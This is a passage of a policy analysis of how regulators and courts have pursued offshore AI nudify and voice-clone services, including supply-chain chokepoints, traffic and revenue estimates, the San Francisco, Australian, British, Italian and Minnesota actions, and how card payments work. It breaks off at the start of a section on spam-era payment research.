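# Enforcement against offshore nudify and voice-clone services, and what it teaches about dangerous frontier AI services

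## How offshore nudify and voice-clone services are built

A nudify service is a website, app or bot that uses AI to turn a photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. These images are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers sexual images of real people, photographed or AI-generated, made or shared without their consent. A voice-clone service uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. Fraudsters use these imitations on the phone to pose as a relative, a boss or an official. Many of these services are offshore, meaning that their operators run or host them where the regulator taking action cannot easily compel anyone to comply.

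Regulators who cannot reach an operator can still put pressure on intermediaries, the companies that a service depends on but does not own. These include card networks, app stores, sellers of domain names, hosting companies and telephone carriers. Pressure on them sometimes closes a service, but sometimes it only causes displacement, meaning that users or operators move to another site, supplier or country. Governments would face a larger version of this problem if somebody abroad ran a dangerous frontier model service, a website, app or programming interface that gives users access to one of the most capable general AI models. Such a service would need far more computing power than a nudify site does, and regulators could try to cut off that supply too.

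AI-generated NCII is older than the nudify trade. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces it to December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nude photos of famous women with a face-swap model. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, found that the software of those years, such as DeepFaceLab, took considerable expertise to use. Diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step, made that expertise unnecessary. The online publication Indicator recounts in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that in 2023 girls in at least nine countries began to discover that male classmates had made nudes of them, which required only a single photo.

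### One purchase, step by step

Users usually reach these services through a search engine, a link on another site or an ad. Staff of the Dutch foundation Offlimits found the ten sites in *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025) with an ordinary Google search, whose first results included pages that rank and promote nudify sites.

Google often supplies the account sign-in too. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) found Google sign-in on 12 of the 20 sites they examined. Lakatos and co-authors found it on 53 of 85 in an audit that Indicator published in July 2025, so the share was about three in five both times. An operator who lost Google sign-in would lose little more than some convenience, since seven of the ten sites in the Offlimits sample log users in by email address, and four of the 20 that Gibson and colleagues examined let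 users start generating images without logging in.

Then the user uploads a photo. Half of those 20 sites mention that the person in the photo must consent, three of them only in the terms of service. Offlimits found no site that checks for consent. Its testers also uploaded AI-generated pictures of people who do not exist. Most sites processed the pictures that looked like minors, but a few blocked them, so such a filter is feasible.

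The processing takes a few minutes. The software marks the clothing in the picture, and an image model fills that area with a made-up body, much as a photo editor fills the gap after removing a lamp post. This technique is called inpainting. On one of the ten sites in the Dutch test, the user can paint over the clothing by hand or press "auto". The resulting picture does not show the victim's real body under the clothing.

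The operator does not need to build the model. According to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), nudify tools typically run on Stable Diffusion or Flux. Both are open-weight models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run them, and no supplier can switch off the copies. Users also adapt these models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on from a handful of photos and leaves the large model unchanged. Ding and colleagues are more cautious, because operators do not disclose which model they run and the researchers know of no study that has traced it. ISD's claim is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

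The model needs a server, which is the hardest part of the chain to see from outside. Lakatos inspected the sites' source code and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provide hosting or content delivery to 62 of the 85 sites. A content delivery network (CDN) is a company whose servers sit between a website and its visitors, speeding up delivery and hiding the site's real host. An outside survey can identify the companies that serve the website, but the model may run elsewhere. Computing time is scarce enough for operators to sell it. An Offlimits tester waited behind 125 other tasks in one site's free queue, and ten of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sell a better place in line. But some people can do without the services' computers. ISD describes 4chan users who follow step-by-step guides, download open-weight tools and generate the same kind of image on their own computers, without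 using a website or paying.

The first one to five images are usually free, and then the user buys credits or a subscription. ISD found typical prices of 10 to 50 cents per generation and bundles from about $10 to $50. Users can pay more for faster processing, watermark removal or images of sexual acts. They pay by card, cryptocurrency or Telegram's in-app currency, and operators often disguise what the payment is for.

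Some customers are businesses. Gibson and colleagues found that five of 20 sites sell access to their model through a programming interface, which a buyer can use to open another site under a new name. That buyer needs a domain name, a web page and a way to collect money, but doesn't have to build any AI.

### Who the suppliers are

Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind AI-generated NCII into eleven categories, grouped under five roles.

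| Role | Category | Examples | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets | LAION-5B | Pictures from which a model learns what bodies look like |
| Creation | Generative AI models | Stable Diffusion, Flux | The image generator |
| Creation | Generative AI interfaces | Nudify sites and apps, Grok | The page where a user uploads a photo |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | X, MrDeepFakes | A place to post the results |
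| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities | 4chan, Telegram groups | Advice and technical help |
| Proliferation and discovery | Search engines | Google, Bing, Yahoo | Visitors |
| Proliferation and discovery | Advertisement platforms | Instagram | Visitors |
| Proliferation and discovery | App stores | Apple, Google Play | Visitors and downloads |
| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms | GitHub, Hugging Face, Civitai | Storage for code, models and datasets |
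| Infrastructural support | Critical service providers | Amazon, Cloudflare, Google sign-in | Hosting, domain names, logins |
| Monetization | Payment processors | Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, cryptocurrencies | Income |

The map is a useful inventory but a less useful guide to where enforcement would disrupt a service, because it groups very different dependencies together. It lists cloud servers, domain names and login buttons as "critical service providers", yet a site can remove a login button in an afternoon and cannot run without a server. The map also covers the whole life of an image, so a nudify operator could lose the services in several rows and stay in business. Of 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes that Ding and colleagues reviewed, the large majority target the individuals who make, request or share the images, and only five explicitly target technology companies or developers.

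### What makes a supplier a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an intermediary or input that many services need, that few suppliers provide and that is hard to replace. The definition contains three tests:

1. **Dependence.** Does the service need the input, or would it run nearly as well without it?
2. **Concentration.** Do few suppliers provide it?
3. **Replacement.** How fast can an operator who loses one supplier find another?

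An input has to pass all three tests of concentration, dependence and replacement. Google sign-in passes the concentration test but fails the dependence test. Open-weight models pass the dependence test, since no nudify site works without an image model, but fail the replacement test badly. Civitai, a site where users share adapted image models, banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses in 2025. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models, according to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite.

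ISD found that most of the sites rely on a handful of mainstream infrastructure companies, and it concludes that a few decisions by those companies could disrupt much of the trade. It adds that operators use standard web software and can move to other providers quickly. Supplier concentration is the easiest test to misread, because a large market share shows only which suppliers operators prefer when every supplier will accept them. The important number for enforcement is how many other suppliers would accept them once the preferred ones refuse, and a survey of current suppliers can't measure that.

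MrDeepFakes, a site with over 650,000 users that hosted deepfake pornography and let users trade it, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider that was never publicly identified permanently withdrew its service. The site's operators also blamed data loss in their closing notice. They could presumably have found another host, but they apparently had no other copy of the archive. A nudify site is much less vulnerable to data loss because its main asset is a model that anybody can download again.

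### How a voice-clone scam differs

A voice-clone scam has almost none of this structure. The fraudster finds a recording of the person they want to imitate, perhaps in a social media video, and uploads it to a speech tool. The tool is usually a general-purpose product, the kind that publishers use for audiobooks and patients use after losing their voices. The fraudster types the words, or speaks them for the tool to convert into the cloned voice, then calls the victim and asks for an urgent transfer of money.

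The suppliers to a voice-clone scam are a voice-tool company, a telephone carrier and whoever moves the money, usually a bank. The voice-tool company may have an office, lawyers and many honest customers. It earns a subscription fee at most, while the victim's money goes to the caller, who is often offshore, more so than the company. A nudify site makes the illegal product, deals with the customers and takes their payments, so closing it stops all three for a while. Closing a voice-cloning company only removes one way of preparing a scam call, and fraudsters don't depend on it heavily, because they impersonated relatives by telephone long before they had cloning software.

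Voice cloning and nudification also cause harm in different ways. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, point out that labels and detection tools suit voice cloning, where fraud depends on deceiving the listener. Warning the listener can stop a voice scam at the last moment, but a fake nude humiliates the person in it even if it carries a visible watermark.

### How large the trade is

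In March 2026 ISD compiled a list of 181 websites where a user can upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. Together they drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest drew more than 9 million. These figures are modelled estimates from the web-traffic company SimilarWeb, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The total counts a person once for each site they visit.

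The 2025 audit by Lakatos put the traffic of its 85 sites at 18.5 million visitors a month, about double the total from a year earlier. The longer list of sites could account for the whole increase, because both totals work out at about 220,000 monthly visitors per site. An earlier count also suggests that the trade itself may not have doubled. The analysis company Graphika found 24 million visitors to the undressing sites of only 34 providers in September 2023 alone, as Murphy (2023) reported in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*.

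The definitions differ as well. ISD included face-swap, video and image-editing tools that lack safeguards, and many people visit those for other reasons. Its ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the top sites on its own list, up 4 percent in six months. ISD's wider definition probably explains the gap, because traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold by the winter, even with the publicity around Grok, the chatbot that X users were then prompting to undress women. Forty million is a fair estimate of the traffic to sites that can nudify images, but it is probably well above the number of people who visit them for that purpose.

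Revenue is even harder to estimate. Lakatos and Indicator estimated that the 85 sites take in up to $36 million a year. They reviewed each site by hand to learn how it makes money, then combined this with data from several third-party platforms to produce what they believe is the first estimate of the trade's turnover. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much, and outsiders can observe prices far better than purchases. Spread over 18.5 million monthly visitors, $36 million a year comes to 16 cents per visitor per month. If a purchase costs $10 to $20, only one visitor in 60 to 120 would need to buy something each month to reach that total. The figure is therefore plausible, but halving the assumed share of buyers would halve it.

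The $36 million figure is also an upper limit, though others have since repeated it as "over" $36 million. But it leaves out sales through Telegram, as Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* notes. The one rough cross-check is a prominent service's advertised claim that its affiliates, who earn commission for sending it customers, have made $2.6 million. ISD recorded a commission rate of up to 40 percent, so this would mean at least $6.5 million in referred sales over the life of the programme. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report for Graphika, could not verify the claim, and a service recruiting affiliates has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

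### Who owns the sites

Nudify websites outnumber the businesses behind them. Privacy services hide the owner's name in the public domain registration records of 144 of the 181 sites, so ISD looked for other traces and examined 28 high-traffic sites by hand. It found at least 12 clusters, each with several domains, by comparing digital fingerprints of the small icon that a browser shows for each site. Shared server addresses revealed five more matches, shared support emails another five, and terms of service confirmed three more. Some operators run several sites to serve different audiences. In one cluster, the operator keeps three promotional accounts on X, each for a different gender or sexual orientation. Having several domains also lets a business stay open if it loses one.

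These traces vary in strength. Thousands of unrelated customers can share one server address at a large host, and two sites may look alike because one resells the other's model. Several traces together are more convincing, and Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) is the best worked example. The investigators linked four brands, Clothoff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. Some Undress addresses redirected to Clothoff, the payment pages used one template, and a single dedicated server held 35 domains with similar names. Itai Tech Ltd was listed as the owner on Undress and Nudify sites and on older saved copies of at least three Clothoff sites.

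When operators name a company at all, they tend to name one in a place that makes enforcement harder, or name several. One of the busiest sites ISD found has company registrations in England (at a residential address in Norwich) and Belize, while its terms of service specify Estonian law. According to ISD, a British company looks respectable to payment firms, Belize keeps ownership opaque, and Estonia has a favourable regime for running digital businesses remotely. One entity collects customers' money and another provides the service. The Estonian-law clause governs disputes with customers and does not bind regulators or victims, though it may discourage them.

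ISD could identify only 14 companies in its sample, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None of the 14 kept to a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership, which ISD takes as a sign that evading regulation is a regular part of the business. Fourteen is a small number, but these operators at least disclosed something, and the majority that disclosed nothing are unlikely to be more open.

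Whether a service is "offshore" also depends on which country's regulator is pursuing it. The few owners that Offlimits could identify included companies in England, Germany and China. The English company is hard for a Dutch regulator to reach but within reach of a British one. Secrecy also exposes a service to more regulators, at least in the European Union, where a service must disclose who runs it and name a legal representative. If it does not, Offlimits notes, every member state may enforce the EU's Digital Services Act against it, though each would still have to find the operator.

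## Fines, injunctions and bans aimed at the operators

The most direct way to close a nudify service is to order its operator to stop, and to punish the operator if it doesn't. Officials have tried this since 2024, first with consumer, privacy and child-safety laws and more recently with laws that ban nudification tools outright. An offshore operator has reason to obey if it has money, staff or valued customers in the country issuing the order, but it can ignore the order if it keeps everything elsewhere.

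### The San Francisco lawsuit

San Francisco seems to have been the first government body to sue nudify operators. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of the 16 most-visited nudify sites in the world. The case, *People v. Sol Ecom*, is a civil suit on behalf of the people of California. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) that two senior litigators in his office, both mothers of teenage daughters, had asked to investigate after reading about girls victimised with AI-made pornography.

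Chiu's lawyers based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice that breaks another law can count as unlawful under this statute, so the lawyers could draw on many laws. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) cites laws ranging from California's rules on sexually explicit deepfakes to federal child pornography law, which the lawyers invoke against the sites that accept photos of children. But several of these laws punish whoever discloses or distributes an image, and the person who does that with a nudify site's images is usually the user. The lawyers therefore also accuse the operators of aiding and abetting their users.

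The original complaint listed some defendants only as "Does", a placeholder for people the plaintiff cannot yet name. Chiu's staff tracked down owners partly by contacting companies that the sites used for search or payment, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI*. By March 2025 they could name ten defendants and attribute 22 sites to them. The table combines that list with the update Chiu gave Mantzarlis eleven months later.

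| Defendant | Location | Sites attributed | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol Ecom | Florida company with a Los Angeles address | 7 | Not stated |
| Briver | New Mexico | 2 | Settled |
| Itai Tech | England | 5 | Default judgment expected |
| Defirex | Estonia | 1 | Default judgment expected |
| CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | 1 | Default judgment expected |
| One individual | Estonia | 1 | Not stated |
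| Two individuals | Spain | 2 | Not stated |
| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | Settled |
| Gaofan Xu | China | 2 | Not yet served with the court papers |

Both defendants who settled are in the United States, and the three companies against which Chiu expects default judgments are in Europe. Five defendants are too few to prove much, but the pattern is consistent with operators responding to a court only when it can penalize them.

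Briver, the first to settle, must pay $100,000 under a judgment that the court approved on May 30, 2025, and neither it nor its owners may operate a site that makes deepfake pornography of people without their consent, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). At the statutory penalty of $2,500 per violation, $100,000 covers 40 violations, or 40 images if each fake nude counts as one. The sites in the lawsuit had together drawn hundreds of millions of visits in a year. The permanent injunction probably matters more than the payment, because a California court can punish an American company that disobeys it.

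Tang fought the case at first, and Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reports two defences. One was Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. The other was that the tool is protected speech. Because Tang settled, this case is unlikely to test either argument. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) noted that lawyers had expected the free-speech question to come up, and it did a year later in Minnesota.

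Chiu's best-known result is the number of sites closed. Ten were offline or no longer accessible in California by June 2025, and eleven by February 2026. A site that blocks Californian visitors counts as closed even if it still serves everyone else.

Court orders also explain only part of that number, because the lawsuit led to closures well before it produced an injunction. Xu's two sites were already unreachable when the city filed its amended complaint in March 2025, and eleven months later nobody had managed to serve Xu. Tang's site had also gone offline by then, as had the two sites attributed to the defendants in Spain. The city attorney's office credits certain domain registrars and registries, the companies that sell and administer web addresses, with helping to take sites down. The publicity may also have scared some operators into closing.

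Chiu's lawyers told the court that without an injunction, the owners of the closed sites were likely to restart them or open similar ones. The defendants in Spain had shown how easy this was in May 2024, before the lawsuit, when they moved the "undress" feature from one site to a new one and assured customers that functions and prices would stay the same.

### Serving papers and winning by default

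Before a court can rule, the plaintiff has to serve the defendant, which means delivering the court papers in a legally recognised way. If the defendant is abroad, the plaintiff usually does this through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which an authority in the defendant's country delivers the papers. China, Estonia, Spain and the United Kingdom all belong to it. The procedure can be slow, and the treaty does not apply if the defendant's address is unknown. A registered company is therefore easier to sue than an anonymous person, even if it uses its official address for little more than receiving mail.

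Defendants who are served with a lawsuit and never answer can lose by default. The judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations without a trial and can grant what the complaint requested but, in California, nothing more. The requests therefore matter a lot in a case where half the defendants may never appear. San Francisco asked for penalties, an injunction against the operators, and orders to the companies that supply them.

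The penalties are the least likely to have any effect abroad. No general treaty obliges a British or Estonian court to collect a Californian penalty. English courts, for instance, do not collect penalties for foreign governments, and they generally refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against a company that had no presence in the foreign country and took no part in the case. The injunction is also weak abroad, because an owner who defies it risks punishment only if they enter the United States or keep assets there. That risk may deter owners who want to do other business with Americans, but it will not deter the rest.

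The orders to suppliers are more promising. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2024) that Chiu had "an uphill battle" but might win by default and obtain orders affecting domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors, which would effectively shut the sites even if their owners never appeared in court. The complaint requests such orders and extends them to companies that provide login services.

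These suppliers are not defendants, however, and American courts usually limit an injunction to the defendants and the people acting in concert with them. A registrar that had only sold a domain name could object, and one outside the United States could ignore the order. Many suppliers would probably comply anyway, because few want to defend a nudify site in court. A default judgment may therefore mostly affect companies that did nothing to provoke the lawsuit.

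Chiu's office does not appear to have announced any of the three expected default judgments by December 2026. It has meanwhile widened its targets, and in July 2026 it sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Chiu had already told Mantzarlis that "we need more people to take responsibility" for the problem.

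### Australia's orders to add age checks

Australia got faster results by asking operators for less. In September 2025, its online-safety regulator, eSafety, officially warned a UK-based company whose three nudify services together received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The services had featured in cases of students making sexual images of schoolmates, and the company marketed options for "schoolgirl" images. eSafety accused it of breaching mandatory industry codes and standards, which require online companies to take meaningful steps against child sexual abuse material. The company withdrew all three services from Australia within months.

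A new owner relaunched the services with age assurance, meaning checks that verify or estimate a user's age. eSafety reports this as a success, and it is one under eSafety's own rules. But an adult who wants a fake nude of a colleague can still use the service, with only a little more inconvenience.

In March 2026 further codes began requiring AI services that can produce sexually explicit material to keep out users under 18. eSafety (2026) contacted a provider in Argentina soon afterwards and received no reply. In May it issued its first direction to comply under the new codes, a formal order that gave the provider 14 days to add safeguards. If the provider refused, eSafety could seek civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million and tell search engines to remove the service from their results. Removal from search results is the more credible threat to a company in Argentina because it does not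 require the company's cooperation.

Traffic to the Argentine service rose sharply over six months, to nearly 40,000 Australian visits in March 2026. The three British-run services left the Australian market during the same period, and some of their users may well have moved to the Argentine one. The rise might also reflect growing interest in nudification generally, but eSafety did not publish the figures that would distinguish between the two explanations. Any estimate of how much the withdrawal reduced visits should still subtract competitors' gains from the 100,000 visits to the three services.

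In June the regulator, eSafety, announced more withdrawals in *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. A company, evidently the one that had received a direction the month before, closed its service and two associated ones to Australians. Visitors could still see the landing pages, with the content blurred, but could not log in. The services said they would stay offline until they had age checks. eSafety had also issued a direction in early June to another provider, which promised to comply within three weeks.

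On this basis eSafety stated that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had either withdrawn or taken measures to comply. The seven break down as follows:

- Three had withdrawn and then returned under a new owner, with age checks.
- Three had closed to Australians until they could add age checks.
- One had promised to comply but had not yet done so.

The claim is about access by Australians, particularly children, and does not mean that seven services stopped making fake nudes. An age check applies to the person who uploads the photo and does not establish whether the person in it agreed or how old they are. eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, concedes that age assurance is not a "silver bullet".

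The approach still has merit, because an obstacle that a determined adult can get past might prevent a good deal of harm among children. Inman Grant points out that many recent cases involving AI-made child sexual exploitation material occurred in schools, where the person making the image is often a child too. A 14-year-old who finds the first few sites closed may give up. Nobody has yet published the evidence that would show whether the withdrawals reduced harm, such as the number of incidents in Australian schools before and after them. A count of visits from Australian internet addresses would not be enough, because it would miss Australians using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

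The operators in Britain and Argentina did not say why they obeyed an Australian regulator, but they gave up little by doing so. Geoblocking, which means refusing users who appear to be in a given country, takes little work, and Australia is a small part of a worldwide market. An operator can give up 50,000 visits a month to avoid a dispute and keep its other customers. If the United States or the whole European Union made the same demand, the operator would lose far more by leaving and might prefer to hide or fight. But a dozen medium-sized countries acting together could make withdrawal expensive without any of them having to win a case abroad.

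eSafety also went after the supply of models. After it raised concerns with Hugging Face, the model repository, the company changed its terms so that account holders must take steps to minimise the risk of people misusing the models they upload to make child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach. This gives the regulator a large company to hold responsible, though it cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded.

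In September 2025, Australia's government announced that it would legislate to ban nudify services. eSafety was still waiting for that law in June 2026.

### Ofcom's fine and the Clothoff cases

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had an easier target because the operator was a British company. Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech, one of the defendants in San Francisco, £50,000 on November 20, 2025 for failing to use highly effective age checks on its site Undress.cc. It added £5,000 because the company had not complied with a formal request for information. Ofcom took into account that Itai Tech had blocked visitors with UK internet addresses soon after the investigation opened.

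The two penalties against Itai Tech total £55,000, or roughly $72,000. The estimate that 85 nudify sites take in up to $36 million a year implies an average of at most about $35,000 per site per month, so the penalties equal about two months' revenue for an average site at the top of that estimate. Itai Tech allegedly ran five sites, and popular ones presumably earn more than the average. The penalties are therefore a nuisance to the company but probably don't make the business unprofitable.

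A penalty also hurts an operator only if it is collected, and Itai Tech's record suggests it may not pay promptly. Ofcom penalised it for its handling of an information request, and Chiu expects it to default in California. Ofcom can at least pursue the debt in its own country's courts, which San Francisco cannot. Yet even with the operator in Britain, the immediate result was the same geoblock that Australia obtained from abroad. Ofcom was enforcing a duty to protect children in the UK from pornography, and a site that blocks British visitors no longer exposes those children to it. But a British geoblock does not protect women elsewhere, or British women whose photos are uploaded by a user abroad.

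Italy's data protection authority used privacy law, which has the advantage of protecting the person in the picture as well as the user, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data. In October 2025 the authority ordered the immediate suspension of Clothoff in Italy after finding that anyone, including a minor, could upload a photo and get a pornographic deepfake, and that the app did not verify the consent of the person shown. According to Digital Watch's *Italy bans deepfake app that undresses people*, the order bars a company in the British Virgin Islands from processing Italian users' personal data. The authority also opened a wider investigation of nudifying apps.

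It is hard to know which company an order should name. Chiu's lawyers attribute Clothoff to Sol Ecom, the company with the Los Angeles address, but only "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but have not yet established it. Bellingcat found Itai Tech's name on older copies of Clothoff pages, and the Italian authority named a company in the Caribbean. All three could be right if the brand has changed hands or if several companies share the work. But an order against one company does not automatically stop another from running the same site, and the site may have a new owner by the time officials work out who owns it.

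Private victims face this difficulty with fewer resources. A teenager in New Jersey who has sued Clothoff's operator faces the same hidden ownership and rules on serving papers abroad as a city attorney. A victim must also show which site generated an image. Chiu told Mantzarlis that this is almost impossible, and gave it as one reason why victims have had virtually no legal recourse. A government plaintiff can avoid the problem by suing over the business as a whole.

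### Laws that ban the tool

None of the actions so far relied on a law that makes running a nudify service illegal in itself. Chiu had to rely on other statutes, Ofcom and eSafety enforced duties to protect children, and Italy used data protection law. Legislators have begun to pass direct bans. The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply in the first week of December 2026, according to The Irish Times' *EU ban on nudification apps is a victory of sorts* (2026), so it has no enforcement record yet. Britain's ban, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, could matter most for operators like Itai Tech, which are based in England and therefore offshore to most other countries.

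Minnesota's law is the first of its kind in the United States and the one courts have begun to examine. Only one legislator across both chambers voted against it, and it took effect on August 1, 2026. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. They also may not make such an image for a user, and nobody may advertise or promote a service that nudifies pictures.

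Minnesota can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to the Minnesota House, compared with $2,500 per violation in Chiu's California case. A person shown in a nudified image can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

Legislators made an exception for ordinary editing software. Davis and Pampuch (2026) explain in *Act Summary* that the ban does not cover a tool that requires "the substantial application of technological or artistic skill" by a human who directs and controls the result. This law therefore does not cover someone who paints a fake nude by hand in a photo editor, though other laws might. The exception fits the history of the trade fairly well, since the harm grew when making these images stopped requiring skill.

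### xAI's challenge in Minnesota

xAI, the American maker of the chatbot Grok, challenged the law in court, rather than an operator of a dedicated nudify site. It sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, and two days later asked for an emergency order to stop enforcement against it, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

xAI's argument starts from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny: the state has to show that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Few people dispute Minnesota's interest in preventing NCII. The dispute is over what else the law catches.

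According to xAI, legislators left out every element that would have limited the law to the harm it targets. The law, it says, does not require that the person shown refused consent, that the company knew what the user was doing, or that anyone shared the image. Nor does it protect companies that police misuse or exempt art, medicine or politics. In a court filing quoted by Masnick and Moody in *nudification*, on the blog Techdirt, xAI argues that the law therefore covers images of shirtless men, medical and religious illustrations, political parody and pictures that users make of themselves.

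Masnick, who has no sympathy for xAI's owner, Elon Musk, thinks the company is right on the law. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts comes from its criminal code and includes the inner thigh. Kathryn Tewson, whom Masnick describes as a legal expert, concludes that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked to appear in a bikini. Masnick also cites *State v. Casillas* (2020), which the state won. Minnesota's supreme court upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent because it required intent and lack of consent and made exceptions for protected speech.

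Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reported the state's reply that its law is narrowly tailored to curb the spread of nonconsensual sexual imagery. The state has also asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that xAI lacks standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the outcome to sue. xAI's suit is in some tension with its claim that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, since the law should affect the company little if those protections work well. But under a law without a knowledge requirement, even an occasional failure could lead to a penalty.

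Positions on Minnesota's nudify ban do not follow the usual political lines. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, an organisation known for defending free speech, had backed the bill (ACLU of Minnesota, *HF 1606*, 2026).

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's emergency request on July 31. On September 4, Frank also refused its request for a preliminary injunction, a longer pause while the case proceeds. Frank reasoned that a company facing urgent harm would not have waited almost three months after the governor signed the law. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities weighed heavily in the state's favour. But the ruling did not discuss whether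 xAI was likely to win on free speech. Masnick objects that three months is a normal amount of time to prepare a constitutional challenge, which seems fair, particularly since xAI sued before the law took effect.

xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays from CBS Minnesota. So one court has let the state enforce the law and a higher one has stopped it, and neither has explained whether the law is constitutional.

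xAI had asked the district court to bar enforcement against the company, but press reports describe the whole law as on hold. If the pause covers only xAI, Minnesota can still enforce the law against nudify sites.

Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. That question is much harder for a general image tool than for a nudify site, because the company behind a general tool may not know that a particular user has bypassed its filters. An operator who advertises a way to "see anyone naked" can hardly claim not to know how the tool is used, so Minnesota could add a knowledge requirement without much weakening its law against dedicated nudify sites.

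Consent is harder to write into the law. None of the sites that Offlimits tested checks for it. If legislators exempted consensual images without saying what counts as proof, every operator would add a tick box and point to it in court. Legislators could instead require the service to verify consent with the person in the photo. That would address the complaint about users who edit pictures of themselves, and existing services would find it nearly impossible to comply. A narrower statute would probably work better against nudify sites than the present one, because it would be more likely to survive.

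Even if the law survives, Minnesota's attorney general would have to serve a company in Argentina or a person in China, just as Chiu does, and a penalty of $500,000 per image is no easier to collect abroad than one of $2,500. The ban on advertising may be more useful, because some of the businesses that promote nudify services have offices and bank accounts in the United States.

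## Cutting off card payments

An operator in Argentina can ignore a court in Minnesota, but it still wants money from customers there, many of whom would like to pay by card. The main card networks, Visa and Mastercard, set rules for merchants in most of the world and can enforce them without finding the operator's address or asking a foreign court for help. More than a decade ago, researchers measured how well this works against people who sold pills and pirated software through spam.

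### From the customer's card to the operator's account

Suppose a customer buys $20 of credits on a nudify site. Five parties take part: the customer, the customer's bank (the issuing bank), the card network, the acquirer and the merchant, which here is the site. The acquirer is the bank that connects a merchant to the card networks and answers for its conduct. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe how the payment proceeds:

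1. The customer types in a card number, and the site sends it to the acquirer along with the price.
2. The acquirer uses the card network to ask the issuing bank for authorisation.
3. The issuing bank checks that the customer has the money. It can also look at which acquirer is asking, from which country, and at a code for the merchant's type of business.
4. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and the acquirer tells the site.
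5. About a day later, the issuing bank transfers the money to the acquirer, which passes it on to the merchant minus a fee.

Small merchants often sign up with a payment processor and never deal with a bank directly. But the processor still works through an acquirer, which is liable for the transactions.

This liability makes the acquirer the weak point. Customers can dispute a charge months after paying, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquirer bears the loss. If a merchant breaks the network's rules, the network can fine the acquirer, increase the fine for each new violation and eventually bar it from offering merchant accounts. Many banks therefore refuse high-risk businesses, a category that includes pornography. A company that accepts them might charge 10 percent or more of each sale, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary shop. It also commonly holds back a tenth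 of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes and fines. A merchant that loses its account can lose this money too, and must persuade another bank to take the same risk.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

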